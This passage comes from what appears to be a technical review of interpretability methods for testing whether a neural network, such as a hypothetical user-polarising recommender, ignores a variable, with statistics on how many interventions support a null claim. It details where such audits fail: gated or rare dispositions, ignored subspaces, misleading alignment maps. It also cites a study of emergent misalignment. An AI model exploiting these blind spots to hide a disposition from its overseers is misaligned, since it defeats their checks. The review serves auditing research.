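For example, let $t=1$ if an item suits the user's tastes and 0 otherwise, and let $z=1$ if the network forecasts a shift to the right and 0 otherwise. In the high-level model, the recommender shows the item exactly when $t=1$. The network does this too, but it also shows new users any item with $z=1$. Suppose that one user in ten is new, and that $t$ and $z$ each equal 1 half the time, independently of each other and of whether the user is new. Swapping the forecast then contradicts the model only when the base user is new, the item doesn't suit them and the source has $z=1$. This happens in $0.1\times0.5\times0.5=2.5\%$ of swaps, so the accuracy is 97.5%.

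This score is high, but a swap that does nothing also scores highly when the high-level model predicts no change. In the shapes task, such a swap would give the wrong answer whenever the high-level model predicted a different one. Accuracy on a negative hypothesis is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also show that the swap replaced the forecast.

### Learning where a variable is

Groups of neurons are often the wrong place to look, because trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that checks whether two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. It stores them in two neurons, rotated by 20 degrees:

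$$y_1=0.94x_1+0.34x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34x_1+0.94x_2.$$

The network rotates its inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ into activations $(y_1,y_2)$ and outputs 1 only if $1.28y_1+0.60y_2=2$. With a base input of $(0,1)$ and a source input of $(1,0)$, copying $x_1$ from the source should give $(1,1)$ and an output of 1. But copying the neuron $y_1$ gives activations of $(0.94,0.94)$ and a weighted sum of about 1.77, so the output is 0. If researchers instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate again, they get $(1.28,0.60)$, the activations for $(1,1)$, and the output is 1.

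Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations on the base and source inputs, $R$ a rotation and $P_k$ the operation that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The activations after the swap are

$$h'=h_b+R^{\top}P_kR\,(h_s-h_b).$$

The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after each swap match the high-level model's. $R$ is one kind of alignment map, a function that matches parts of the activations to variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, for trained networks that solve a version of the task with pairs, earlier work found no good alignment with groups of neurons, but that rotating a layer was enough to reveal one.

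### Subspaces that the network ignores

A negative hypothesis can pass this test for a trivial reason. The argument is an inference from the definitions above, not a published theorem. Let $f$ be the function that the later layers compute from a layer's activations, and suppose that they ignore the direction $w$, so that

$$f(h+aw)=f(h)$$

for all activations $h$ and all numbers $a$. A swap along $w$ changes $h$ only by a multiple of $w$, so it never changes the output. If researchers align the forecast with $w$, the model with no arrow from the forecast to the decision scores 100%. It would also score 100% if they aligned $w$ with the user's age or the day of the week.

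Researchers can rule out the silliest cases by requiring that a probe can read the forecast from the subspace. But the network may hold two copies and read only one, as in Jiang's example. Suppose a layer's activations are

$$h=(z,\,z,\,t),$$

and that the item's score is $h_1+h_3$. If researchers align the forecast with the second activation, every swap leaves the score unchanged, although the score is $z+t$.

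Distributed alignment search can make this worse. If researchers train the rotation on a causal model with no arrow from the forecast, any direction that the network ignores fits perfectly, so training does not favor the copy of the forecast that the network uses. They need to locate the forecast some other way, for example by training the alignment on an output that should depend on the forecast, if the recommender has one. They should use the hypothesis with no arrow only afterwards, when they test the forecast's effect on the ranking.

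Even then, researchers need to show that no other activation carries a forecast that the network goes on to use, and that later layers don't rebuild one from the remaining information. Requiring the subspace to hold all the information about the forecast that the decision could use would be too strict, because a layer usually retains enough information about the item and the user for later layers to compute the forecast again. As with concept erasure, researchers can test what information remains by swapping the subspace and checking whether probes still recover the old forecast from the rest of the layer.

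In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in 2022, researchers list what the decision is supposed to depend on and resample everything else. They take each activation's value from another input that matches the original on whatever that activation is supposed to carry, or from a random input if the activation isn't supposed to matter. For $h=(z,z,t)$ and the hypothesis that only tastes matter, $h_3$ would come from a different item that suits the user equally well, while $h_1$ and $h_2$ would come from random items. The score would then change whenever $h_1$ did, so scrubbing would detect the dependence that the swap of $h_2$ missed, and researchers wouldn't need to know where the forecast was.

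But a failed scrub is ambiguous, because the score might have changed only because the hypothesis left out something harmless, such as article length. A successful scrub is more informative if the forecast varied among the resampled items. If items that suit a user also tend to shift the user's views in the same direction, many replacements will have the same forecast as the original. The usual measure is also an average over inputs, so a dependence that affects few users may hardly change it.

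### Any algorithm can fit any network

Rotations are a restricted kind of alignment map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the relation becomes trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
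- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activations produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm on normal inputs.

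Under these assumptions, at least one alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network for all interventions built from values that occur on real inputs.

The proof relies on the fact that a countable set of inputs leaves almost all of the space of possible activations unused. The alignment map gives each activation pattern that an input produces a code in which any one coordinate is enough to identify the pattern. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, which usually gives a code that no input has. The map can send that code to any unused pattern, so it acts as a lookup table and sends it to one for which the network outputs whatever the algorithm would output after the swap.

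The theorem means that an abstraction found with unrestricted maps cannot show that a variable is unused. For any recommender that meets the assumptions, researchers can write two algorithms that make the same decisions as it does on every real input. The first uses the forecast to make its decision, while the second computes the forecast but decides directly from the item and the user's history. By the theorem, both are perfect abstractions of the network, so researchers could report 100% accuracy for the second algorithm whether or not the network uses its forecast.

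Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice by training flexible non-linear maps on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to work out which of two people receives something, as in the circuit study of GPT-2 small. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appeared. The maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

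### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard build the restriction into their definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. They note that much research has used linear maps to find variables in language models, including variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations.

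Sutter and colleagues are less confident that networks encode features linearly. They cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in a language model's activations, and count it as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe research by the same group as showing linear features with more than one dimension. The disagreement matters for a claim that a network doesn't use a variable, because a linear search can miss a forecast that the network stores as the product of two activations.

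Other replies concern how to test the map. A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain, and Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in training. The 100% scores on random networks came from held-out examples that used familiar names, so holding out random examples is not enough. In the recommender, researchers could train the alignment on some newspapers and topics and test it on others.

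Researchers can also compare the trained network with a random one. If the same kind of map fits both equally well, the fit provides no evidence about what the network learned. This comparison is less useful for testing the hypothesis that a network does not use the forecast, because a random network may not use it either, in which case it should also pass. A better comparison is a network known to use the forecast, which should fail.

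A linear map can make an unused variable appear to affect a model's output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is 1 if the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can treat a mixture of the two directions as one variable. Swapping that variable between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman then makes the model prefer "are" to "is", as if gender determined number.

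This works like the combined patch in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, except that the direction controlling the verb is one the model normally uses. A swap along a line halfway between the two directions may only partly shift the verb toward the plural, but a map that also stretches the space can complete the shift. In a real model, Pythia-1b, pure rotations had some effect on this nonsensical task, but the effect was strong when the rotations were followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

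A proposed variable for addition gave similar results. Researchers had suggested that language models track whether to carry a one when they add two-digit numbers. In Llama 3.1-8B, the slightly more flexible map found a subspace that seemed to control the carry, but removing the subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. *Parasite Features* notes that self-repair might explain why the drop was so small, but treats the result as strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the subspace.

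In the imagined model with the extra neuron, gender seems unused if researchers align it with the neuron alone, because swaps leave the verb unchanged, but it seems to control the verb if they align it with the mixture. The first conclusion is right in this case. But in the network with activations $(z,z,t)$, aligning the forecast with an activation that affects nothing gave the wrong conclusion. The accuracy of the swaps therefore doesn't show which alignment to trust, even if researchers consider only linear alignments.

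### More than one correct description

Researchers broadly accept that a fit need not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states that more than one alignment map can exist between the same pair of models. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it. Non-uniqueness matters for a negative claim only if the alternatives disagree about the arrow from the forecast to the decision.

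A high-level causal model can omit the forecast and still fit a network that polarises its users. Under the earlier rule $D=s\cdot z$, the recommender pushes each user further in the direction they already lean. Here $s$ is the user's leaning and $z$ is the forecast, and both are 1 or −1. The same state can be described by $z$ and the product $p=s\cdot z$ without losing information, because $s=p\cdot z$. In this description the decision is $D=p$, so changing $z$ while holding $p$ fixed has no effect, and the high-level model needs no arrow from the forecast to the decision.

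*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses an equivalent change of variables with zeros and ones. In its example, setting one of the original variables to a fixed value becomes, in the new description, copying one variable into another. The paper also proves which changes of description are always safe when each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. Researchers can change the coordinates inside each block in any reversible way, and move coordinates around as long as they keep track of the blocks, without breaking any abstraction built on those blocks. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction. Replacing $s$ with $s\cdot z$ mixes two blocks, so it isn't safe.

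Some of the non-uniqueness is therefore harmless. The harmful part comes from the choice of what to hold fixed when changing the forecast. When testing for manipulation, researchers have good reason to hold the user's leaning fixed, because they want to know whether the network treats the same user differently when the forecast changes. Holding $p$ fixed instead would mean changing the user's leaning whenever the forecast changed.

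The same mistake can happen without an unusual description. Once the network has computed $p$, later layers may contain both $p$ and a leftover copy of $z$. Swapping $z$ in one of those layers has no effect because the network has already used it. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the forecast $z$ before it influences anything else, or repeat the test at every layer.

Interventions can sometimes distinguish between algorithms that always give the same outputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute a formula of the form "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each variable is true or false. The formula "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)" always gives the same answer as the first. Using interventions, they found a place in the network that carried "$o_1$ and $o_2$", which favoured the first formula. This is evidence about which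 computation the network performs, but it depends on the class of maps they allowed.

Researchers still disagree about how to choose that class. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the choice should depend on what a computational explanation is for, and stress generalisation and prediction. *Parasite Features* argues that combining two causally unrelated directions is inherently unfaithful to the network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues had earlier argued that using a direction that doesn't affect the output isn't necessarily a fault. None of these positions makes high accuracy sufficient by itself. To support a negative claim, researchers need independent evidence of how the network encodes the forecast.

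### Where the interpretation fails

Suppose researchers have that evidence and the model with no arrow scores 95%. The other 5% of swaps could be scattered errors, or they could all involve the same kind of user. In the earlier example, one user in ten was new and only 2.5% of swaps failed, because many swaps couldn't change the decision. If one user in five were new and the other proportions stayed the same, the model would score 95% even if the network acted on its forecast for every new user.

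Accuracy is only one way to summarise a partial fit. Geiger and colleagues allow any measure of distance between the two models' outputs and any statistic of those distances, and note that earlier work on causal abstraction used the largest distance instead of an average. The largest distance suits a negative claim better, since a single large effect is enough to refute it.

Li and colleagues developed a method for finding the inputs on which an interpretation fails. It has four steps:

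1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps in both directions between them give the results that the high-level model predicts. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either known facts about the input or the network's own activations.

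One test of the method used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model, which was asked questions about a list of ten groups of items, such as who filled which cup with which drink. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the group's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the bucket that fitted the hypothesis contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one. Most of the remaining questions were about the middle groups. When a classifier used only position to select new inputs, accuracy on swaps among them was 90%. It was 98% when the classifier used features of the model's activations. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover a known failure.

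In another test, they looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represented the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was only 14.3%. The method found that swaps were about 98% accurate among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities but mostly failed between languages, so the subspace didn't represent language in general.

This result also shows how a bucket can mislead someone testing a negative hypothesis. If every item in a bucket has the same forecast, swapping forecasts between items changes nothing, whether or not the network uses the forecast. Researchers should therefore count only pairs with different forecasts when they judge a bucket.

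In the recommender with special treatment for new users, the method ought to work fairly well. Swaps between most inputs agree with the high-level model. The exceptions all involve the 5% of inputs that pair a new user with an unsuitable item. Each of these inputs fails to connect with those where $z=1$, which are about half of the other inputs. A classifier given each user's length of membership could then identify the group.

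But two details of the procedure could hide the problem. First, it keeps only the inputs that the network "gets right". Showing a new user an unsuitable item counts as an error, so this filter removes cases in which the network has already acted on its forecast. In the example, the filter halves the share of failed swaps, from 2.5% to about 1.25%. Researchers looking for an unwanted disposition should keep those errors and examine them first. Second, the 98% threshold allows exceptions. If unsuitable items for new users made up less than about 2% of inputs, the method could put every input into a single bucket and classify all of them as well interpreted.

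## How many interventions does it take to support a claim of no effect?

A swap that changes one decision in fifty will leave ten decisions in a row unchanged about 82% of the time. Researchers who run too few tests can therefore miss the forecast's effect even if they find the forecast, replace all of it and measure the right output. Random tests can show that an effect is probably smaller than some limit, and more tests allow a lower limit, but they cannot show that the effect is exactly zero.

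### Undetected effects and negligible effects

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were zero. If the data would not be surprising enough, researchers report no significant effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that the study may have been too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, because a test with few enough questions could not detect any difference.

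An equivalence test assumes that there is an effect large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Researchers choose a margin $m$, the smallest effect that would matter to them, and run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the effect is $m$ or more, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is $-m$ or less. If researchers can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the data support the claim that the effect lies between $-m$ and $m$. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

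Suppose researchers swap the forecast and measure how often the recommender puts a partisan clip first. The estimated change is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.5 points. An ordinary test finds nothing, since the estimate is less than half a standard error from zero. The smallest margin the data support is

$$|\hat\Delta|+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}=0.2+1.645\times0.5\approx1.02.$$

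The researchers can claim that the effect is smaller than about 1 point, but not that it is smaller than half a point. If the recommender fills 100 million top slots a day, an effect of 1 point would put a partisan clip first a million more times a day. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so lowering the bound to 0.3 points would take about 68 times as many tests if the estimate stayed the same.

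Researchers can also calculate in advance the smallest effect a test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4 points in this example. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends reporting this minimum with every null result, and not running the experiment if no feasible sample could detect the effect of interest.

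The margin of 1.02 points came from the data, but a strict equivalence test needs a margin chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such data-derived margins exclusion bounds, and treats a result as inconclusive if the bound is wider than any defensible margin. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins chosen after seeing the data.

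### A bound from 11,216 trials

Interpretability papers rarely report such bounds, but Ferrara (2026) did in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara altered activations inside eight language models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. Sham runs used the same question but left the activations unaltered. Ferrara measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model's report points more strongly to a change in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, or 0.07 percentage points above chance, and the equivalence test bounded the advantage below 0.15 percentage points.

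Ferrara also checked that the experiment could have detected an ability to report changes. In a separate test, a model fine-tuned to make such reports correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Linear probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, so both models contained information about whether a run had been altered.

The bound covers only the answers that Ferrara scored. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the confidence it attached to that answer was lower in altered runs than in sham runs, and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

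Running more tests makes the bound on an effect more precise, but it does not correct an intervention that measures the wrong effect. In a transformer layer, an output projection mixes the contributions of all the attention heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of removing one head: zeroing its activations before the mixing, and zeroing the same channels afterwards, when they contain parts of every head's contribution. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

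### Effects that are large but rare

The average effect can be small even when the effect is large in a few cases, so researchers also need to bound how often the decision changes. The formula with the standard error fails here. If 10,000 swaps leave every decision unchanged, the estimated effect and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the bound is zero too.

A better bound starts from the chance of missing the effect. If a swap changes the decision in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

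$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

By the rule of three, if 10,000 independent tests find no changed decision, the rate of change is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no change. If one decision in the 10,000 did change, the bound would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000.

In the earlier example of a gate that opens for one user in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 users has a 37% chance of containing no such user. A sample of 30,000 reduces that chance to 5%.

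The tests must be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model that gave misaligned answers to all sorts of questions after training on narrow bad advice. When Nadaf removed a small subspace from the activations throughout that training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The main comparisons used 50 answers to each of eight questions and four answers to each of 75 others, or 700 answers per training run. If all 700 were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4% on the misalignment rate. If answers to the same question always agreed, there would be only 83 independent tests and the bound would be 3.6%. Nadaf therefore uses the question, not the answer, as the statistical unit. Similarly, 10,000 swaps on the histories of 100 users may provide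 little more evidence than 100 independent tests.

### The minimum cost of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to claims about how a network computes. It defines a certificate as a rule that lets researchers stop after any trial and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability that they assert it is at most $\alpha$.

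Let $\theta$ be the network's true mechanism and $\theta'$ a mechanism that would make the claim false. For each intervention $a$, let $P^a_\theta$ be the probabilities of its possible results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'})$ is the average evidence against $\theta'$ from one trial of $a$, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If researchers spend a share $w_a$ of their trials on intervention $a$, the information distance is

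$$D^*(\theta)=\max_w\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

It is the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when researchers divide their trials in the best way. He, Wu and colleagues proved that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

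trials. For $\alpha=0.05$, the numerator is about 3. If $D^*=0$, no number of trials is enough.

The rule of three is a special case. Suppose the claim is that swapping the forecast changes fewer than 1% of decisions. The minimum cost depends on the true rate:

| True share of decisions that change | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 0.00155 | about 1,900 |
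| 0.9% | 0.0000523 | about 57,000 |

When the true rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. A claim of no effect therefore takes the fewest interventions to support when the true effect is zero and the margin is wide.

### Equal behaviour, different mechanisms

The information distance can be zero if researchers only watch behaviour. He, Wu and colleagues built a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a chain, whose units only pass signals forward. For every input, the two have the same output probabilities after two steps. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. This measure, which comes from a contested theory of consciousness, is how much causal power a system loses when it is cut into parts. No number of experiments that set the input and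 read the output after two steps can distinguish the two networks. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Trained networks also reach the same behaviour in different ways. In one experiment, 30 small recurrent networks learned to compute the parity of a sequence with 100% accuracy. For each network, He, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. A set qualified if copying in its activations from another input made the network give that other input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

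They repeated the analysis with attention heads on the two-name task that Wang and colleagues used. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models of the same design, differing from one another only in their random seeds, needed two each, and the pair was different in each model. A company that retrains its recommender therefore can't assume that the components it tested in the old network do the same job in the new one, even if both recommend equally well.

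### One set of heads or every set

The claim "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" is existential, so a single set that passes the test establishes it, however many other sets fail. He, Wu and colleagues tested such claims on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and recorded each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need beforehand. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Some claims had about $10^{26}$ possible sets, but this added relatively few interventions. A search proposed a few promising sets, and only later tests on new prompts counted as evidence.

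"No smaller set carries the answer" is a universal claim. One exception refutes it, so researchers have to clear every smaller set. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate of set $S$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the minimum cost is the sum of the costs for all the sets:

$$\log(1/\alpha)\sum_S\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S,\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates. At a threshold of 90%, clearing all the single heads in a model took between 672 and 2,560 interventions. Clearing all the pairs, in the models where they tried it, took between about 110,000 and 330,000.

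The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested has 336 heads. The figures below for sets of three and four heads assume two interventions per set, which is about what the smaller sets needed.

| Heads in each set | Number of sets | Interventions to clear them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 672 to 800 |
| 2 | 56,280 | about 113,000 |
| 3 | about 6.3 million | about 12.5 million |
| 4 | about 522 million | about 1 billion |

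Two failed interventions are usually enough to rule out a set that switches the answer at least 90% of the time, because such a set would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. To show that no pair switches the answer in more than one case in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 interventions per pair by the rule of three, or 169 million for all the pairs.

The claim "no pair is sufficient to switch the answer" is therefore much weaker than "no set has any influence". In GPT-2 small, no pair of heads reached the 90% threshold, but the best pair switched the answer 46.6% of the time. A recommender in which two heads could reverse nearly half of all decisions would pass the same test. The experiments also exchanged only attention heads at the last position in the text, so they do not rule out effects from MLP blocks or earlier positions. Every certificate holds only for the distribution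 of prompts that the researchers sampled, which came from a few sentence templates.

The number of sets matters most when researchers don't know which components represent the forecast. If they could change the forecast everywhere in the network at once without changing anything else, they would have only one intervention to test. About 3,000 runs with no changed decisions would then bound the rate of changed decisions at one in 1,000, however many heads the network had.

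### Stopping early and choosing what to test

The usual 95% confidence interval assumes that researchers fixed the number of tests in advance and looked at the result once. In practice they often check results as they go, stop when the result looks clear, and concentrate on whatever looks interesting. Each of these habits makes it more likely that they will be misled by chance.

He, Wu and colleagues measured how often tests wrongly support the claim that some small set of heads carries the answer. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, which made the claim false, and then checked whether any set's measured rate passed it. At least one set passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certification method certified none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

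Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a general method for patching effects, interchange-intervention accuracy and other scores between 0 and 1. It replaces the confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2,\dots$ for which

$$\Pr(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the true average score. Because all the intervals are right together with probability $1-\delta$, researchers can look after every test and stop whenever they like. The simplest version divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, which makes the intervals wide. After 10,000 tests with $\delta=0.05$, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

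Asiaee gets narrower intervals by treating the tests as a series of bets. Suppose researchers want to rule out that a swap changes 1% of decisions. A gambler bets that each decision will stay the same, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 1%. If the rate really were 1%, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount, so researchers can reject that rate once the gambler reaches it. At the largest stake Asiaee's method allows, each unchanged decision multiplies the money by 1.005, so reaching 20 times the starting amount takes about 600 unchanged decisions in a row. A gambler who staked everything each time would need only about 300, as in the rule of three, but would lose it all at the first changed decision.

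The betting method reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in most of Asiaee's comparisons. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, it took 102 runs instead of 1,875 to certify that restoring the circuit recovered at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour. The reduction is greatest when results vary little, so the method suits claims of no effect, where nearly every result should be zero.

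Researchers who see a few changed decisions will want to test more cases like them. To keep the average correct, Asiaee gives less weight to interventions that the researchers chose more often than they would have at random. Suppose 10% of source items are partisan clips. If researchers draw 70% of their source items at random and the other 30% only from partisan clips, partisan clips make up 37% of the tests, so each gets a weight of $0.10/0.37\approx0.27$. This correction prevents bias but does not guarantee that fewer tests will be needed. In experiments on pruned networks that recognise handwritten digits, choosing interventions according to past failures took a median of 3,800 tests to certify a network that only just met the threshold, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. Random sampling also needed fewer tests to show that a poor network fell below a threshold, with a median of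 88 compared with 118.

Testing many components requires another correction. If researchers report a separate 95% bound for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, about seven of the bounds could be wrong by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of heads, so bounding each head's rate at one in 1,000 would take about 8,000 tests per head instead of 3,000. The universal claims that He, Wu and colleagues certified do not need this correction, because each is a single claim with one threshold. If such a claim is false, at least one set reaches the threshold. Researchers can then assert the claim only if they wrongly clear that set, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

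With any of these methods, researchers still need to say which interventions a bound covers. Asiaee compared a digit recogniser with a version that lacked half of the 512 hidden units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, researchers who put a bound on the effect of small changes in a recommender's forecast would have to test large changes separately.

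## Why is absence on tested inputs weak evidence about other inputs?

Suppose researchers find every copy of the forecast, replace them all on 10,000 inputs and see no decision change. The rule of three gives a likely upper bound on how often the forecast affects decisions on inputs from the same source. The network could still have a disposition that appears less often than that, or one that depends on a kind of input the sample left out.

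### The argument from untested inputs

The argument against extending a null result to other inputs has three premises:

1. Researchers find circuits, fit probes and choose alignments on particular inputs, and they usually patch in activations that particular inputs produced.
2. A network can compute its output differently on other inputs.
3. A disposition may need conditions that none of the tested inputs meet.

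If all three are true, a null result is mainly evidence about the tested inputs and others that the network processes in the same way. To apply it to other inputs, researchers need a reason to think those inputs are similar to the tested ones in every respect that matters to the disposition.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which describes how the methods work, or the third, since a disposition can exist even if its conditions never arise. The second is an empirical claim, and it holds for the gated rule $D=s+gz$, where tests on long-standing users give no evidence about new ones.

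### How much 10,000 tests should change a belief

A null result is worth more if the disposition would probably have shown itself in the tests. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before testing, that the network has the disposition, and let $p$ be the share of test inputs on which the disposition would be active. If a test always detects an active disposition, the probability after $n$ independent tests with no effect is

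$$\frac{\pi(1-p)^n}{\pi(1-p)^n+(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi=10\%$ and $n=10{,}000$, the results are:

| Share of inputs on which the disposition is active | Chance that every test misses it | Probability of the disposition after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 9.9% |

The tests almost rule out a disposition that is active on one input in a thousand, but they hardly affect the probability of one that is active on one input in a million. A recommender that fills 100 million top slots a day would still act on the rarer disposition about 100 times a day. Lowering the probability of that disposition from 10% to 1% would take about 2.4 million tests.

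Researchers rarely know $p$. If they split the 10% equally between $p$ values of one in a thousand and one in a million, the probability after testing is about 5.2%, nearly all of it from the one-in-a-million case.

The formula uses how often the disposition appears among the test inputs, which may differ from how often it appears in use. Suppose the recommender favours partisan clips only in the week before an election, and researchers take all their inputs from a year without an election. Then $p=0$ in the tests, and the probability that the recommender has the disposition stays at 10% however many tests they run.

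### Circuits that vary with the inputs

If a network computes differently on different inputs, it should use different components. Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with five language models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. They then listed the components that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. This list covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

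The stability of heads and blocks is of limited use because most tasks used the same ones. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but the important neurons for one example overlapped little with those for most other examples.

Some of this variation comes from the method. Li and Subramani estimated importance in two ways and compared the resulting circuits for the same task. Only 23% of the heads and blocks that appeared in either circuit appeared in both, and for neurons the overlap was 16%. The 3.9% figure therefore isn't a direct measure of how much the network's computation changes. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that even the rule for breaking ties matters. Two versions of a model seemed to share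 most of their important attention heads under a fixed rule, but far fewer when the researchers broke ties at random.

Changing a few examples can also change the circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to prevent this by running a discovery method many times, each time on a random subset of the examples. They kept a component if nearly every run included it, excluded it if nearly every run left it out, and otherwise made no decision. If each run drops an example with probability $q$, and a decision needs agreement in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, then with high confidence the decision survives any

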